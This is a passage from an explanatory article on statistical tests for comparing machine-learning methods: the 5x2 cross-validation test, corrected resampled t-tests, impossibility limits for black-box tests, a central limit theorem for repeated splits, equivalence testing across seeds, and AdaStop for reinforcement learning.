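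Suppose that there are J such results, with sample variance s². They behave like a single group of correlated test examples, as in the previous section. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is larger than s²/J, the t-test's estimate, by a factor of about

1 + Jρ/(1 − ρ)

This factor grows with J, so with enough splits almost any two methods will appear to differ significantly.

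Dietterich measured how often five tests wrongly found a difference between equally accurate methods, first in simulations and then, for four of the tests, with real learning methods. The t-test on random splits made this error very often. The t-test on tenfold cross-validation had the most power but a somewhat elevated false rejection rate. McNemar's test on a single split had a low false rejection rate.

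Dietterich also proposed a new test, the 5×2 cross-validation test. The analyst splits the data in half, trains both methods on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. Five repetitions give ten differences in error rate. The two training sets in each repetition do not overlap, and the spread of the two differences gives a variance estimate. The test statistic is

t = (first difference) / √(average of the five variance estimates)

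which the analyst compares with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. In Dietterich's experiments, this test had an acceptable false rejection rate and slightly more power than McNemar's. He recommended it when the analyst can afford to train each method ten times, and McNemar's test when only one run is possible.

Dietterich warned that McNemar's test is safe for comparing methods only if the variation between training runs is small. It would fail badly on the 1,000 image classifiers. The numerator of the 5×2 test uses only one of the ten differences, so reordering the repetitions can change the result. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, proposed a version that uses all ten and found in simulations that it had fewer false rejections and more power.

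Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, kept the t-test on random splits but corrected its standard error. With n₁ training examples and n₂ test examples in each split, the corrected statistic is

t = (average difference) / (s √(1/J + n₂/n₁))

with J − 1 degrees of freedom. The uncorrected version has only 1/J under the root. If the correction is exactly right and each test set contains a tenth of the data, a nominal 5% test without it rejects a true null hypothesis about 15% of the time with 10 splits, 33% with 30 and 57% with 100.

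The correction is only approximate because ρ is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio replace it with n₂/(n₁ + n₂), which would be right if each loss depended on the test example but not on which examples were in the training set. Two splits would then be correlated only because their test sets share examples. The correction therefore ignores overlap between training sets, and the resulting variance can be too large or too small. In ordinary tenfold cross-validation the test sets do not overlap, so the same assumption would imply a correlation of zero and no correction.

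Nadeau and Bengio tried the tests on 500 samples of 300 examples from a letter-recognition data set, at a nominal level of 10%. The uncorrected t-test on repeated splits rejected far too often, and a t-test on a single split, which is closely related to McNemar's test, also rejected more than 10% of the time. The corrected test and the 5×2 test both stayed close to the nominal level, but the 5×2 test had the least power.

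### The limits of assumption-free tests

Luo and Barber prove that no test can do much better without either assumptions or a great deal more data. They separate two questions:

- Which of these two trained predictors has the lower risk?
- Which of these two methods has the lower risk, averaged over all the training sets of size n that it might receive?

They consider black-box tests, in which the analyst may train both methods any number of times, on real or simulated data, but may not use knowledge of how the methods work. Cross-validation is one example. The test must keep its level for every pair of methods and every population.

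Let G be the amount by which B's average risk is lower than A's, and G_max the largest possible risk difference between any two predictors. If the analyst has N examples in total and N is large, the power of a level-α test is at most about

α (1 + G/G_max)^(N/n)

The table gives this limit for α = 0.05 and G_max = 1. G_max is 1 when predictions are scored as right or wrong and a perfect predictor is possible.

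| Data available | B better by 1 point | B better by 5 points | B better by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 training set | 5.1% | 5.3% | 6% |
| 10 training sets | 5.5% | 8.1% | 31% |
| 50 training sets | 8.2% | 57% | no limit |
| 100 training sets | 13.5% | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means only that the theorem no longer rules out a power of 100%, not that a real test would achieve it. If the loss has no upper bound, a similar theorem for tests that compare a single method with a fixed threshold limits their power to α, however much data there is.

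An argument like the one behind the Bahadur–Savage theorem explains the formula. Suppose B is better by 5 points. Imagine modified versions of the two methods that behave as before unless the training set contains an example of some rare kind, in which case A's predictor is always right and B's is always wrong. If one training set in 21 contains such an example, the modified methods have equal average risk. But an analyst with only one training set has a 95% chance of seeing no such example, and would then get the same results as with the original methods. Retraining on subsets or simulated data does not help, because the analyst does not know which kind of example to try.

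The same argument limits claims of equivalence. Suppose two methods have equal risk and an analyst wants an 80% chance of establishing that they are within 2 points of each other. With α = 0.05 and G_max = 1, N must be at least 137 times n. By contrast, a few thousand held-out examples are enough to establish that two trained predictors are this close.

One possible way around these limits is to assume algorithmic stability, which means that removing one training example barely changes the trained predictor's losses. Let β be the average size of the change in loss on a new example. For a deterministic method, Luo and Barber show that a trained predictor's risk differs from the method's average risk by at most 2nβ on average. If β shrinks faster than 1/n, this gap disappears as n grows, so testing one pair of predictors also compares the methods that trained them.

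If losses lie between 0 and 1, the weaker assumption that β is at most 2/n leaves the limit on power the same as with no stability assumption. In the case above, removing one training example matters only if it is of the rare kind, so the imagined failures add only about 0.05/n to β. A method can therefore meet the assumption and still fail on one training set out of 21.

### A central limit theorem for repeated splits

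Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proves a positive result for a different target, the average risk of the predictors that the analyst actually trained on the various splits. The estimate is the average test loss over all the splits, and it is approximately normal in large samples. For an average loss, the main conditions are:

- The examples are i.i.d.
- The losses have slightly more than a finite variance.
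- As the data grow, the trained predictor's loss on a new example approaches that of some fixed predictor. This limit need not be a good predictor, and the approach can be arbitrarily slow.
- The number of folds stays fixed, which rules out leaving out one example at a time.

Earlier theorems of this kind required the predictor to stabilize at a particular rate, which is hard to verify for complex methods such as neural networks.

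Cross-validation also makes better use of the data than a single split. When half the data are held out for testing, a single split gives twice the variance of cross-validation, and averaging over ten such splits reduces this to 1.1 times. Fava recommends using a small number of folds and as many repetitions as computing time allows.

The result does not contradict Luo and Barber's. Because the predictors may approach their limit very slowly, the interval need not contain the method's average risk over new training sets. It covers the average risk of the trained predictors, which is also the risk of choosing one of them at random for each new case. For squared error, averaging their predictions does at least as well. The two risks can differ even when the outcome is binary, contrary to what Fava states. If the outcome is 1 and two predictors give 0 and 1, their average squared error is 0.5,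 while the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25.

The normal interval can also fail when the two methods being compared approach the same predictor. The variance given by the usual formula then tends to zero, and the interval may be too narrow. This seriously limits its use for showing that two methods are equally good. Fava offers a separate procedure for this case that first tests whether any of the trained predictors beats a simple baseline and allows for the dependence between splits.

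### Equivalence over repeated training runs

Variation between seeds is easier to study than variation between training samples, because a new run takes computing time but no new data. Knopov and Shvai therefore test whether two methods are equivalent when each is trained repeatedly on the same data. Each run contributes one score, such as its accuracy, so the sample size is the number of runs, not the number of test examples. If all the runs use the same training and test sets, the conclusion applies only to those sets.

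The analyst fixes a margin Δ and applies two one-sided tests to the difference between the methods' mean scores. Its standard error, in the form due to the statistician B. L. Welch, is

SE = √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of runs. This allows one method to be more variable than the other. If the methods are in fact equal and have the same standard deviation s, the number of runs per method needed for a power of 0.8 is about

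17 (s/Δ)²

plus one or two more when the number is small. Knopov and Shvai advise against using fewer than five.

The first example compares two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The score is the probability that the model rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. The two methods averaged 0.702 and 0.708, and the equivalence margin was 0.01. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so the test did not show equivalence. With runs this variable, it would have shown equivalence only about 3% of the time even if the methods had been identical. A power of 0.8 would take about 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, and about 42 if the true difference were the observed 0.0056.

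The figure of 12 is very uncertain because two runs per method give little information about the standard deviation. If the scores are normal, the data are compatible with anything from 4 to about 430 runs. Knopov and Shvai suggest first estimating s from a small pilot experiment. When they tried this on the 1,000 image classifiers, with five pilot runs per method, the final test succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time instead of 80%. Using an upper confidence bound for s raised this to between 78% and 80% but required about 50% more runs.

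They also compared methods that had many more runs, matched by seed. Adam and SGD are two rules for updating a model's parameters. The other rows compare two learning rates (step sizes) for BERT on three language tasks.

| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and SGD, images | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | yes |
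| Learning rates, MNLI | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | yes |
| Learning rates, SST-2 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | not shown |
| Learning rates, RTE | 25 | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | no |

With two of the ten pairs, the test would have shown Adam and SGD to be equivalent for just 4% of the possible choices of pairs. Matching by seed did not help here, because the accuracies of runs with the same seed were slightly negatively correlated. Matching by test example usually gives a positive correlation.

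The test assumes that the average scores are approximately normal, so it is not distribution-free. On the 1,000 classifiers, whose accuracies have a long lower tail, it wrongly declared equivalence at most 5.5% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. But Knopov and Shvai warn that it can do much worse if a few runs fail completely. If one run in 20 fails, a set of five runs will include no failures 77% of the time. Accuracy is bounded, so Hoeffding's inequality could provide a guarantee, but showing equivalence within 2 points would then take about 15,000 pairs of runs.

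### Deciding when to stop training

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, and repeated training runs can give very different scores. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, surveyed 18 papers from a 2022 conference that used a common set of simulated robots. Eleven relied on three to five runs, and only three used more than ten. Their test, AdaStop, lets researchers add runs in batches and stop early if the difference is clear:

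1. Train each agent N times and record the scores.
2. Calculate the absolute difference between the agents' total scores so far.
3. Shuffle the agents' labels within each batch many times and recalculate the difference.
4. Stop and reject if the observed difference is extreme enough. Otherwise train another batch, up to a maximum of K batches.

Each of the K looks may use α/K of the permitted error. With five runs per batch and six looks, the first look can reject only if every score of one agent is higher than every score of the other. For more than two agents, AdaStop also controls the family-wise error rate.

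Shuffling is justified if the two agents' scores have the same distribution, and AdaStop's error guarantee for finite samples covers only that null hypothesis. If only their mean scores are equal, the guarantee holds only as the batches become large. In one simulation, two agents had equal means but one occasionally scored much higher than usual, and a nominal 5% test rejected up to 20% of the time. Mathieu and colleagues recommend allowing for at least 30 runs per agent, though the test often stops sooner. When they compared the methods SAC and TD3, AdaStop reached a power of 0.82 with an average of about 12 runs per agent. Earlier researchers had needed 15 for a power of 0.8 with tests that fixed the number of runs in advance.

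AdaStop is less useful for showing that agents are equally good. On one task, it had not found a significant difference between SAC and another method, PPO, after 30 runs of each, and Mathieu and colleagues report that the two "perform equally". But even an ordinary t-test with 30 runs per agent reaches a power of 0.8 only if the difference is at least 0.72 times the standard deviation across runs, so AdaStop could easily have missed a considerable difference.
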